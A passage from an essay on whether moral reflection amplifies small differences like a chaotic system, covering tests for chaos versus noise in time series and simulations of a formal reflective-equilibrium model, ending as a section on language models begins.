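| Amplification | same endpoint | different endpoint from nearly every start | multiplies by a similar factor at each step, then levels off | each tenfold improvement adds the same number of steps |
| Noise | different endpoints | no further apart than exact reruns | depends on the noise, not on the initial gap | soon adds nothing |
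| Hidden difference | same endpoint | little or no difference | stays about as large as the difference that caused it | a finite amount is enough for good |
| Fork | same endpoint | same endpoint, except near the threshold | one jump, with little growth before or after | knowing the side is enough for good |

An experimenter can't tell amplification from a fork with a single altered rerun and has to try many starting points. Adding 0.001 to Tomas's starting weight changes his endpoint only if the weight was between 0.499 and 0.5, which happens about one time in a thousand. The same change would eventually separate two versions of Ines from almost any starting weight.

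Noise and amplification can also occur together. Suppose random influences push two exact reruns apart or together by 0.001 at every step. If the rule of reflection halves every gap, the gap can never exceed 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + …, or 0.002. If the rule leaves gaps alone, the typical gap grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches about 0.01 after a hundred. If the rule doubles every gap, the two reruns can be at opposite ends of the range after ten steps. So even when exact reruns differ, we can tell from how the gap grows whether the rule amplifies differences.

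### How far ahead knowledge of the start reaches

Suppose a forecaster knows the rule of reflection but has measured the starting state with a small error e₀. If the rule has a positive Lyapunov exponent λ, the error after n steps is about e₀ multiplied by e^(λn). The forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, and solving for n gives the *forecast horizon*:

n = ln(Δ/e₀)/λ

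If errors double at each step, measuring a thousand times more precisely again adds about ten steps to the forecast. In the random network with three inputs per node, where λ is ln 1.5, the same improvement adds 17. The formula works only while the error is small compared with the whole range. It also uses an average growth rate, so a particular forecast may last longer or fail sooner. Hana's errors, for example, shrink in the months when she splits her money evenly.

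We can derive a similar law without a distance by using the shift, which deletes the first digit of a binary sequence at each step. A forecaster who knows the first m digits can predict the leading digit now and for the next m − 1 steps, but no further. Each additional known digit extends the forecast by one step. The entropy of the shift is one bit per step, which equals ln 2 in the units used earlier.

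More generally, a system with an entropy of h bits per step has about 2^(hn) distinguishable histories of n steps. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities, so identifying one history takes about hn answers. If the answers are as informative as possible, k extra answers about the starting state extend the forecast by about k/h steps.

For example, suppose someone's record of high and low months can contain any sequence except two lows in a row. There are 2, 3, 5 and 8 possible records of one, two, three and four months, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. The numbers eventually grow by a factor of 1.618 each month, so the entropy is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per month. Ten extra bits therefore extend the prediction by about 14 months.

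The two laws agree for the doubling map, because a thousandfold better measurement gives about ten more binary digits. They also agree for the shift under the distance (1/10)ᵐ. The exponent is then ln 10 instead of ln 2, but knowing ten more digits reduces the initial error by a factor of 10¹⁰, so the gain is again ten steps. Under the distance 1/m, the exponent is zero and the first formula can't be used, but the second still gives ten steps.

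Noise limits what better measurement can achieve. Suppose errors double at every step, the forecaster tolerates an error of 0.1, and random influences can add as much as 0.001 to the error at each step. The table shows for how many steps the forecast is certain to stay within the tolerance.

| Initial error | Steps without noise | Steps with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 5 |
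| 0.000001 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.000000001 | 26 | 6 |

When a forecast fails because of a hidden difference, extra knowledge doesn't help until it includes the missing fact, which solves the problem permanently. Once the forecaster learns what Paul believes about fish, later meetings don't make that knowledge out of date.

This contrast is less sharp when the list of commitments is finite. If Leila has 100 yes-or-no commitments, her state contains at most 100 bits, and a forecaster who knew all of them and her rule could predict her views forever, even under amplification. But under amplification the last few bits matter as much as the first, because a single mistake can ruin the whole forecast, as in the random network with three inputs per node. If Leila's commitments hardly affected one another, a mistake about one would spoil the forecast for only a few.

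### Records that nobody can rerun

Programmers can rerun a language model almost exactly, but nobody can return a person to an earlier state. Often there is only one record, such as a person's monthly ratings of how much animals matter. Scientists have the same problem with weather and epidemics, and have developed several tests for such records.

*Nonlinear forecasting as a way of distinguishing chaos from measurement error* (Sugihara and May, 1990) examines how quickly forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. The method predicts what will follow the latest entries in a record by finding earlier stretches that resemble them and checking what came next. In a chaotic record, the predictions are good one step ahead but get worse further ahead, because similar stretches separate. In a regular cycle with independent measurement errors, the predictions are imperfect but about equally good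 however far ahead they reach.

This test can give a false positive when the noise is correlated over time. Suppose someone's concern for animals moves up or down a little at random each month. Next month's rating will be close to this month's, but the rating in five years may be very different, so forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, even though the person doesn't amplify small differences. To distinguish the two cases, Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, examined how the prediction error grows with time. For a simple random drift, the typical error doubles when the forecast reaches four times as far ahead, whereas under steady amplification it doubles after a fixed number of steps.

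Another approach compares the record with artificial records that are random by construction. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, call these *surrogate data*. The simplest surrogates are shuffled copies of the record, which show whether the order of the entries matters. A more demanding test checks whether each value could be a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. To make surrogates for this test, one breaks the record into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up. The result has the same average, spread and correlations over time as the original, but no other structure.

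One then calculates some statistic Q, such as the typical forecasting error, for the real record and for every surrogate. If the surrogates have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the strength of the evidence is

|Q − μ|/σ

A large value means the simple random model is wrong. It doesn't show chaos, because a steady cycle with some noise, or a random process with a more complicated rule, could produce the same result.

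Theiler and colleagues also found that a standard estimate of the Lyapunov exponent was often positive for surrogates, even though the process behind the surrogates shrinks small differences. They therefore avoided using the estimate as a statistic in the paper. Anyone who calculates a positive exponent from a record of moral opinions should check whether random data would give one too.

Measuring too often can also mislead. In one test, a chaotic computer simulation was sampled at very short intervals, and the 4,096 values seemed to show that only a few variables were at work, but so did the surrogates. When the simulation was sampled thirty times less often and pairs of values close together in time were ignored, its data differed very clearly from the surrogates. Someone who asks people every day about views that change over months could make the same mistake.

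The test can work with fairly short records if the system is simple. For a chaotic rule with one variable, 512 values were enough to detect the extra structure even when the noise was as strong as the signal. Adding several independent chaotic series together weakened the evidence. Collecting 512 monthly ratings would take more than 42 years. The method also assumes that the process doesn't change during that time, which is hard to believe of a person between the ages of 20 and 62. *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* (Theiler, Linsay and Rubin, 1992) considers the limits of surrogates and of forecasting tests for records with very persistent rhythms. Surrogates reproduce a nearly perfect rhythm badly because randomly shifted waves of similar frequency interfere with one another.

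### What the tests have found

Economists have worked hard on such methods, mostly with financial data. Theiler and colleagues describe one analysis that compared stock returns with shuffled copies, and another that used the money a trading rule would have made as the test statistic. The second analysis distinguished real stock prices from surrogates based on several random models, which is evidence against those models but not evidence of chaos. Many economists favour models in which earlier price changes partly predict the size of the next change but not its direction. Such a process is random, even though it has structure that shuffling destroys.

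Their data closest to psychology are two brain-wave recordings from different parts of one resting person's head, each with 2,048 values. One showed no significant difference from the surrogates. The other differed by about eight standard deviations but gave no sign of a chaotic system with few variables, and they had seen no such sign in any brain recording. They also report that the ecologist Stephen Ellner found several plausible alternatives to chaos that might explain measles and chickenpox records previously claimed to be chaotic. Their clearest success came from a physics laboratory, where 2,048 measurements of convection in liquid helium suggested chaos with about four variables.

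These results are at most weak evidence against chaos in people's values, because the tests need long, stable records of simple systems. But someone who claims to have found chaos in a record of opinions would be claiming more than researchers could show for brain waves.

### Tests that need only an ordering

Moral opinions have no agreed unit, but a person can often say that they care more about strangers than they did last year. Bandt and Pompe (2002), in *Permutation Entropy*, devised a measure that uses only such comparisons. Their example series, 4, 7, 9, 10, 6, 11, 3, contains five runs of three consecutive values. Two rise throughout (4, 7, 9 and 7, 9, 10), two rise and then fall below their starting point (9, 10, 6 and 6, 11, 3), and one falls and then rises above it (10, 6, 11). The other three possible orders don't occur.

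*Permutation entropy* measures how evenly the orders occur. If p is an order's share of the runs, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the orders. Shares of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 give 1.52 bits. The maximum is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, when all six orders are equally common. Changing the scale doesn't affect the result if the values stay in the same order. Amara and Bruno, whose exchange rates between species drifted apart under ordinary distance but not under logarithmic distance, would therefore get the same permutation entropy on either scale. Bandt and Pompe tried the measure on the logistic map, where it closely followed the Lyapunov exponent over thousands of values of b between 3.5 and 4.

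Permutation entropy has weaknesses that matter for moral opinions. If a series is constant except for independent measurement errors, however small, its permutation entropy is at its maximum. The answers of someone who never changed their mind but filled in a rating scale a little carelessly would look completely random. The method also assumes that equal values are rare, but any three entries in a yes-or-no record include at least two that are equal. Bandt and Pompe suggest breaking occasional ties by adding small random amounts. On a five-point survey scale, where ties are common, these additions would create much of the randomness that the test is supposed to measure.

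Orders that never occur can be more informative. At b = 4, Hana's taste never falls twice in a row. It falls only when it is above 0.75, and each fall takes it below 0.75, so it rises the next month. If her monthly tastes were independent random numbers, one sixth of all runs of three would show two falls in a row. A ten-year record contains forty separate runs of three, so the probability of never seeing two falls in a row would be less than (5/6)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1,500.

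*Forbidden patterns and shift systems* (2007) treats such *forbidden patterns* as a hallmark of deterministic rules. Any longer pattern that contains a forbidden one can't occur either, so the number of missing patterns grows very quickly with length. *Forbidden ordinal patterns in higher dimensional dynamics* (2007) proves that systems with several variables also have forbidden patterns under certain conditions, such as when the rule is continuous and its permutation entropy is finite.

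But a pattern may also be missing because the record is too short. Bandt and Pompe could estimate the entropy of patterns of six values from about 1,000 data points. There are 720 such patterns, so a record of 100 values would lack most of them even if it were random. *ordpy* (2021), a paper on software for this kind of analysis, found that the number of missing patterns in random walks approached zero as the walks got longer. Noise has the opposite effect on a deterministic series, because it produces patterns that the rule forbids. When *ordpy* added more and more noise to the logistic map, the map's missing patterns disappeared too.

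Correlated noise is again a problem. *Causality and the Entropy-Complexity Plane* (2011) points out that a pattern missing from an observed series could indicate either a random process, with or without correlations, or a noisy deterministic one. For example, if someone's concern for animals rises steadily over the years with small random setbacks, two falls in a row may be very rare although no rule forbids them. *Noisy-chaotic time series and the forbidden/missing patterns paradigm* (2011) mentions studies of missing patterns in financial series and in epilepsy, but says that such work had considered only uncorrelated noise.

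Even a truly forbidden pattern shows only that the process is deterministic, not that it is chaotic. Once Tomas's weight for loyalty is below one half, it falls at every step, so five of the six patterns are missing, yet his process is not chaotic.

### When chaos and chance fit the same record

In theory, entropy can distinguish chaos from noise. *Role of chaos for the validity of statistical mechanics laws* (2008) defines chaos as having finite entropy per unit of time, while noise that can take any value in a continuous range has infinite entropy, because finer measurements keep revealing more unpredictable digits. But at any fixed level of detail, both entropies are finite. For yes-or-no records, this difference can't separate the two, because a series of fair coin tosses and the shift both have an entropy of one bit per step.

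Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues show in *Chaos or Noise* (2000) that limited detail can make a noisy system look chaotic. They measured how long a gap of a given size takes to grow by a fixed factor, which gives a separate growth rate for each size of gap. They compared two simulated systems, one of which is chaotic and multiplies every small gap by 2.4 at each step. The other follows nearly the same curve, but its curve is made of 10,000 short pieces that each shrink small gaps to 0.9 of their size. Random noise of up to 0.0001 is added to this second system at every step, and without it the system would not be chaotic. For all gaps larger than the noise, the two systems have practically indistinguishable growth rates.

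Paul could be like the second system. His reflection might correct very small differences while tiny random moods push him from one short piece of the curve to another. Anyone who measured his views too coarsely to detect the effects of these moods would see what looked like steady amplification of differences. Cencini and colleagues therefore propose calling a record deterministic or random only over a stated range of scales, whatever the underlying process.

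They also quote a limit on how much detail a record can provide. Suppose the motion has dimension D, roughly the number of variables that matter, and an entropy of h per step in natural units. To recognise a deterministic rule, we must compare runs of m consecutive values, with m greater than D. If the record has N values, the largest scale at which the rule is visible can exceed the smallest by at most a factor of

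(N/e^(mh))^(1/D)

Suppose we want this factor to be 10, with h = ln 2 and m = D + 1. We then need at least 40 values for one variable, 6.4 million for five, and about 20 trillion for ten. No diary could be long enough if moral reflection depends on even five independent quantities.

In a real case of this kind, physicists recorded about 150,000 positions of a particle suspended in a liquid and concluded that the molecules moved chaotically. Critics estimated that excluding one of the non-chaotic explanations would take at least 10³⁴ positions. Cencini and colleagues point out that the group had also assumed from the start that the system was deterministic, and conclude that the distinction between chaos and noise makes sense only in special cases, such as systems with very few variables. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* reaches the same conclusion.

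More data wouldn't always show whether a process is deterministic or random. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proves that every random process has a deterministic counterpart that gives the same observations. Each state of the counterpart contains the whole sequence of past and future outcomes, and the rule moves one place along the sequence at each step. Werndl calls this a cheat from a philosophical point of view, because the state encodes whatever will happen. This construction is an extreme version of including Ruth's lecture timetable in her state.

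Deterministic systems can also look random without being designed to. The *baker's map* stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and places the right half on top of the left. An observer who records only whether a point is in the left or right half at each step gets a series statistically identical to fair coin tosses, as Hana's friend did.

A finer instrument rules out independent coin tosses, because the point's present position restricts where it can go next, but it doesn't reveal the rule. Suppose the observer divides the square into 1,024 equal cells. From any cell, the point moves to one of two cells, each half the time, regardless of how it got there. A random process that chose between the same two cells by tossing a coin would give a statistically identical record. Werndl proves that for a large class of chaotic systems, some random process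 of this kind matches the system as closely as we like.

Irregular records don't require chaos. If we repeatedly rotate a circle by an irrational fraction of a turn, the distance between nearby points never changes. But any instrument with finitely many readings will sometimes give the same reading at two different times and then different readings one step later. An observer could also describe this record with a random process.

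Werndl argues that if a process is random at some tiny scale, a random model of it is preferable to a deterministic one, even if nobody can observe that scale. When nobody knows whether the process is random, the choice depends on other evidence and theories. Werndl thus rejects both the view that the choice is free and the view that the deterministic model is always better because it would survive any improvement in measurement. In *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions*, Werndl (2011) extends the results to continuously changing processes and again finds that the probabilities of different observations can't settle the choice. For moral reflection, the other evidence might come from psychology, such as findings on whether chance events in the brain are large enough to affect a person's judgment.

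These results apply to an observer who doesn't intervene. If an experimenter could return a point to its exact starting position, the baker's map would repeat its path, while the random process would usually take a different one. If the experimenter could only return the point to somewhere in the same cell, the baker's map would, like the random process, go to each of two possible next cells half the time. Reruns can therefore distinguish chaos from chance only if the experimenter controls the state in more detail than the records show.

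### Changing an outcome but not its probability

Another way to look for sensitive dependence would be to make a small change for half of a large group and compare the two halves. The philosopher Brett Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, gives a reason why this can fail. In the standard illustration of chaos, a Brazilian butterfly flaps its wings, and a month later Texas is struck by a tornado that would not have happened if the butterfly had stayed still. Park argues that in a chaotic system the probability of a tornado is practically the same whether or not the butterfly flaps its wings.

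Both claims can be true because a butterfly can flap its wings, or not flap them, in many slightly different ways. The ways that lead to a tornado are so finely mixed with those that don't that they make up the same proportion in both cases. Park relies on a property of many chaotic systems called *mixing*. If A is any range of starting states and B is any range of later states, the probability of B given A approaches the overall probability of B as time passes.

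Hana's taste at b = 4 behaves this way. Suppose a thousand versions of her start between 0.2995 and 0.3005, and another thousand start 0.001 higher. After twenty months, about half of each group will favour concerts. An experimenter comparing the groups would conclude that adding 0.001 had no effect, but it changes which side about half of the individuals are on.

A comparison of groups would also show no effect if the change did nothing. Park's example is a man who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas. The tornado occurs however he sneezes. Comparing groups can't distinguish a change that does nothing, like the sneeze, from one whose effects are amplified, like the butterfly's, so an experimenter looking for amplification has to compare each individual with an altered rerun of the same individual.

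A fork is easier to detect in this way. If a small change moves everyone's weight for loyalty towards 1, a few people near the tipping point will cross it, and the proportion who end up loyal will rise. Moral reflection may also stop before it has mixed people's views thoroughly. Reflection that amplifies differences for twenty steps and then stops would be similar to a coin toss, which Park describes as only quasi-chaotic because it is sensitive to small changes but not to arbitrarily small ones.

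This affects the worry that people have no reason to feel bound by conclusions that could easily have been different. If Vera's reflection were fully mixing, she might now hold other views if she had read a different essay first. But her choice of first essay would not have made any particular set of distant conclusions more likely, so choosing it more carefully would not have improved her chances of reaching the right ones.

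## A computer model of reflective equilibrium

A computer model of reflection makes it easy to do the exact reruns that are impossible with Vera and Paul. One such model simulates the method of reflective equilibrium. Someone who uses this method starts with commitments on a topic, looks for a few principles that account for them, and then adjusts each to fit the other until neither needs further revision.

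Critics had complained that this description was too vague to assess, so *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned it into rules that a computer can follow.

### How the model scores an outlook

The model starts with a pool of N sentences and their negations, and a fixed list of arguments that determines which sentences imply which others. A person can accept a sentence, reject it by accepting its negation, or have no view, so there are 3ᴺ possible sets of commitments. The person also has a theory, a set of sentences from the same pool that serve as principles. A theory must be consistent with all the arguments. Commitments may conflict with each other given the arguments, as long as the person never accepts both a sentence and its negation.

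The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

account = 1 − (a/N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)²

faithfulness = 1 − (f/N)²

*Account* measures how well the theory's implications match the person's commitments, where a is the number of commitments that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each implication on which the person has no view. *Systematicity* is high if a theory has few principles, p, and many implications, q, which include the principles themselves. *Faithfulness* falls as f, the number of initial commitments the person has dropped or reversed, increases. Adding commitments doesn't reduce it.

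The total score is a weighted sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness, which Beisbart and colleagues weight at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their main examples. Because of the squares, the first failures lower a score only slightly and further ones lower it more. In a pool of four sentences, the first commitment that a theory fails to imply lowers account by 1/16, and the second lowers it by another 3/16.

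The person first holds their commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest score. They then hold the theory fixed and choose the commitments with the highest score. They repeat both steps until neither changes anything. When several options tie for the highest score, the person keeps their current one if it is among them, and otherwise the model picks one at random.

Every run halts because there are only finitely many states and a person can never return to an earlier one. They can't return because, under the tie rule, they change their theory or commitments only if this raises the score.

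### Reversing one of Nora's commitments

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- *Judge*: a judge must not frame an innocent person, who would be executed, to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- *Switch*: a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
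- *Bridge*: a bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save five workmen.
- *Let Die*: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

Let Die implies Judge and Bridge, and contradicts Switch. Suppose Nora initially accepts Judge, Switch and Bridge and has no view on Let Die. Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. The table compares some theories she could choose first. It leaves out faithfulness, which doesn't depend on the theory.

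| Principles | Sentences implied | Account | Systematicity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let Die | 4 | 0.894 | 1 | 0.842 |
| Judge, Switch, Bridge | 4 | 0.994 | 0.750 | 0.809 |
| Judge, Switch | 3 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.803 |
| Judge | 1 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.763 |

Nora chooses Let Die, which contradicts one of her commitments but implies the other two with a single principle. She then accepts Let Die as a commitment and rejects Switch. This lowers her faithfulness to 0.9375, but keeping Switch would have lowered account by the same amount, and account has more weight. Her theory now implies all her commitments and nothing else, so the run halts.

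If Nora had initially rejected Switch, she would have chosen Let Die again and reached the same endpoint. The two versions of her no longer differ after one round.

Suppose instead that Nora initially accepts Judge and Switch but rejects Bridge, so she thinks that pushing the man is permissible. Let Die now contradicts two of her commitments. Her best first theory adopts all three commitments as principles. They imply that Let Die is false, and she accepts this. Now that she has four commitments, a theory with any two of the three principles scores 0.827, against 0.813 for all three. The three pairs tie, so the model picks one at random, and Nora drops the commitment that the pair doesn't imply. A single principle then scores slightly better than the pair, and she drops another commitment. She ends up rejecting Let Die and holding only one other view, which is equally likely to be that diverting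 the trolley is permissible or that pushing the man is. In both cases she no longer has a view about the judge, although nothing counted against her original one.

We can measure how far apart the endpoints are by writing 1 for a sentence Nora accepts, −1 for one she rejects and 0 for one on which she has no view, then adding up the differences. Freivogel uses this measure, divided by its maximum of 2N. Reversing Bridge changes the starting point by 2. Both resulting endpoints differ from her original one by 6, out of a possible 8, so the difference triples. Reversing Judge also triples it, because Judge and Bridge play the same role in the arguments.

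The run halts, so a long-run Lyapunov exponent can't show this. We can instead calculate the ratio

R = difference between endpoints / difference between starts

R is less than 1 if reflection reduces a disagreement and more than 1 if it enlarges it. R is 0 for Switch and 3 for both Bridge and Judge.

The gap in the Bridge case goes from 2 to 6 in Nora's first revision of her commitments, then to 5 or 7 depending on the random choice, and back to 6. One large jump like this is typical of a fork, whereas steady amplification would increase the gap by a similar factor at each step.

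The new endpoints score no higher than the original one. When Nora starts by rejecting Bridge, four endpoints tie for the highest possible score, 0.975: the two she can reach, her original endpoint, and one where her only view is the one about the judge. They tie partly because every theory with a single principle gets full marks for systematicity, however little it implies. Freivogel and his colleague Sebastian Cacean list this as a shortcoming of the measure in *Summary*, the last chapter of a later assessment of the model. If a principle scored higher for implying more, Let Die would win the tie, though Nora might still not find it by revising her theory and commitments in turn.

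### When chance breaks the tie

Two of the illustrations by Beisbart and colleagues happen to differ only in whether someone starts by accepting or rejecting one of seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. Someone who starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 has equally good reasons to adopt 1 or 2 as their principle but can't adopt both, so the model picks one at random. If they start by rejecting 6 instead of accepting it, they always end up with 1.

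The two possible endpoints are 10 apart, out of a maximum of 14. Reversing sentence 6 therefore gives an R of 5 if the random choice in the balanced case favours sentence 2, and an R of 0 if it favours sentence 1. Two exact reruns from the balanced start also end 10 apart half the time, so an experimenter who ran each start only once could easily attribute a chance difference to the reversal.

Random tie-breaking is noise, so we have to hold it fixed when we look for sensitive dependence. We can do this by ranking all possible theories and sets of commitments at random before the experiment and letting the highest-ranked option win every tie in both runs, which makes the model deterministic. Giving both runs the same series of random numbers isn't enough, because the runs may meet different ties. We can repeat the comparison with many rankings to see whether the result depends on the ranking.

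Not all of the amplification in these examples comes from chance. If we leave the fractions in Nora's three measures unsquared, she meets no ties when she starts by rejecting Bridge. She keeps all three initial commitments and rejects Let Die, and this endpoint is again 6 away from her original one. If she starts by rejecting Switch, the difference still disappears.

### How many endpoints one start allows

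Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. One variant drops the squares. Another lets the person change their view on only one sentence at a time, which is probably closer to how people reflect, and the third combines both changes. They generated 200 random sets of arguments, with six to nine sentences each, and 20 random starts for each set, then ran every start with 36 combinations of weights. According to their *Introduction*, this gave 576,000 cases, or 144,000 for each model. When options tied, the program followed all of them, so the results cover nearly every endpoint that random tie-breaking could produce.

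Dividing the totals in the chapter *Full RE States* by 144,000 gives approximate averages per starting point. A path is one complete series of revisions, and different paths can lead to the same endpoint.

| Model | Paths per start | Different endpoints per start |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Without squares | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| One sentence at a time | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| One sentence at a time, without squares | 9.0 | 1.6 |

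So even someone who knew a person's exact starting point, arguments and weights often couldn't predict where the original model would take them. (The averages slightly understate this, because the program stopped processing cases with more than 400 paths.) Changing one sentence at a time produces many more ties, but most of the paths later meet again, especially in the version without squares. The number of steps decided by chance is then a poor guide to how much chance affects the endpoint.

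Ties are also the only way the path can matter in the original model. Freivogel points out that a person in the model considers every possible theory or set of commitments at once, rather than one after another. The model therefore leaves out dependence on the order in which people make their adjustments. Some philosophers object that reflective equilibrium has this dependence, and people often have it in mind when they call reflection chaotic.

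### How often different starts agree

Beisbart and colleagues ran their seven-sentence example from 500 random starts to check how often runs reach the best possible score, and 95% did. Freivogel instead studied whether different starts lead to the same result. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and ran the model from two random starts for each. He counted only *full equilibria*, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies all the person's commitments and nothing else. Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 could reach at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those, or 77%, could reach only one.

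This suggests much less room for chance than an average of 3.2 endpoints, but the two studies counted different things. Freivogel counted only full equilibria and chose weights that often lead to them. The later study used many combinations of weights, and only 9% of the original model's endpoints were full equilibria.

In 2,444 pairs, each start led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two equilibria were the same in 648 of these pairs, or 27%. Freivogel also tried other weights. The table gives his average similarities as differences, where 0 means identical views and 1 means opposite views on everything.

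| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs with the same endpoint | Difference at the start | Difference at the end | End divided by start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

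On average, reflection brings people slightly closer together or leaves them about as far apart. Agreement is rarest when faithfulness has the most weight, but the differences hardly grow, because people who are reluctant to give up their initial commitments keep their disagreements too. In the versions without squares, Freivogel and Cacean prove that people never give up an initial commitment if faithfulness has more weight than account. A reversed commitment then stays reversed, so R is at least 1 even if nothing else changes.

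Freivogel argues that systematicity brings people together by leaving them fewer attractive theories to choose from. I think the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, since the weights for systematicity and faithfulness vary together. In the first three rows, where the weight for faithfulness stays at 0.10, agreement is highest when systematicity has the most weight, but there is no steady trend.

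These averages don't rule out sensitive dependence, because most of the pairs started far apart. Under the chaotic tent map, two randomly chosen estimates are on average a third of the range apart, both at the start and after any number of steps. The ratio is therefore 1, even though the map doubles small gaps. A better clue is that people who start with more similar views in Freivogel's simulations also tend to end with more similar views, so the size of the starting difference still matters at the end, unlike in the random network with three inputs per node.

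He then ran each of 30 sets of arguments from all 2,186 possible starts, leaving out only the one with no views at all. Typically, about 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, but they led to only about 22 different equilibria. In one case, 1,143 starts led to 22 endpoints, half of which were each reached from 23 starts or fewer. Yet for every set of arguments, each sentence was accepted in some endpoint and rejected in another.

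Most starts can be near a border even when there are few endpoints, though this looks like Tomas's process, where small changes mattered only near a border. For example, if people who began with an even number of commitments always ended at one endpoint and people who began with an odd number always ended at another, adding any one commitment would change where they ended up. We can't tell from Freivogel's count how the starts that lead to each endpoint are arranged.

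In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model to study a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium* describes another model, in which people can use each other's commitments and rules as guides. Both models concern agreement within groups, so they don't isolate the effect of one person's starting point.

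### A distance that the person uses

In the model, the person decides what to believe partly by counting differences, which moral reflection may not involve. Changing how we weighted Leila's commitments did not change her rule of reflection. But if Nora gave Bridge a higher weight, both account and faithfulness would change, and she might end up with different views. Beisbart and colleagues left out such weights to keep the model simple, but say the weights would be easy to add.

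If people really reflected as in the model, we could ask which differences mattered to them instead of choosing a distance ourselves. But the count behind faithfulness isn't a metric, because adding a second commitment counts as 0 and removing it counts as 1. Freivogel's measure fixes this by also counting additions. Another measure in the later assessment counts any change of view about a sentence as 1, so rejecting a sentence one used to accept counts the same as becoming undecided about it. By that measure, Nora's reversal of Bridge changes her starting point by 1 and her endpoint by 4, so R is 4 instead of 3.

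The counts also depend on how the modeller divides a moral view into sentences. If the modeller split Bridge into three sentences about bridges of different heights, giving it up would count three times as much.

Nora's initial commitments remain part of the score, and therefore part of her state, even after she abandons them. Changing one of them changes both her starting point and the standard by which she judges every later outlook. A fairer comparison with the networks, whose rules stay the same, would also test changing one of her current commitments halfway through a run while keeping the record of her initial commitments fixed.

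Only the model's weights can vary continuously. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if two sets of weights produce the same run without random choices, every set of weights between them does too. This is because the score is a weighted sum, so an option that beats its rivals under two sets of weights also beats them under any average of the two. The possible weights therefore fall into a finite number of regions. A small enough change in the weights makes no difference except on a border between regions, so the model is not sensitively dependent on them.

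Like any finite system, the model can't show sensitive dependence on its starting commitments in the strict sense, but reversing a single commitment could still have large effects from nearly every starting point.

### The experiment still to run

No one seems to have published a study that changes one initial commitment at a time, holds the tie-breaking fixed and measures the effect on the endpoint. Freivogel ran the model from every possible start, so his runs already include the pairs needed for such a study. With seven sentences, there are 7 × 3⁶, or 5,103, pairs of starts that differ only in one reversed commitment. Across his 30 sets of arguments, that makes 153,090 pairs.

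The analysis would have to include endpoints that aren't full equilibria, because otherwise it would leave out more than half of the starts. For each pair, it would calculate R under many random rankings of the options. It would report both the average and the share of starts from which at least one reversal leads to a distant endpoint, because an average of 1 could mean that every reversal persists, or that six out of seven disappear and the other grows sevenfold.

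Seven sentences are too few to show much, because the starts differ by 2 and the endpoints by at most 14, so R can't exceed 7. The experiment would need larger and larger pools. If one reversal changes about the same share of a person's final views as the pool grows, the model magnifies small differences, as the random network with three inputs per node does. If it changes only two or three views even in a large pool, the effect stays local.

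The original model can't handle large pools of sentences. One reconstruction of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on trolley cases has 25 sentences, so a person would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each revision. Freivogel and Cacean warn that their results for six to nine sentences are not a solid basis for conclusions about larger pools.

The variants that change one sentence at a time can handle more sentences, and they also give differences more time to grow. In the original model, people often revise their commitments only once before they stop, as the chapter *General Ensemble Properties* reports, so a difference hardly has time to grow step by step. In the variants, people take more steps, and the number of steps seems to increase with the size of the pool. An experimenter could then see whether a gap multiplies gradually or appears in a single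 jump, as Nora's did.

The experiment should also use arguments that people actually make, since nearly all the simulations so far used random ones. As in the networks of yes-or-no commitments, the pattern of connections may affect how far a change spreads. Real moral arguments may connect a few general principles to many particular cases, as Let Die does. Reversing a view about one case might then have little effect unless it leads the person to give up one of those principles.

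## Language models that deliberate in rounds

Researchers have already run the kind of experiment on language models that is still missing for reflective equilibrium. A language model is a program that continues a text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one other than the highest-scoring token. At temperature 0 it always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same text should always get the same continuation.

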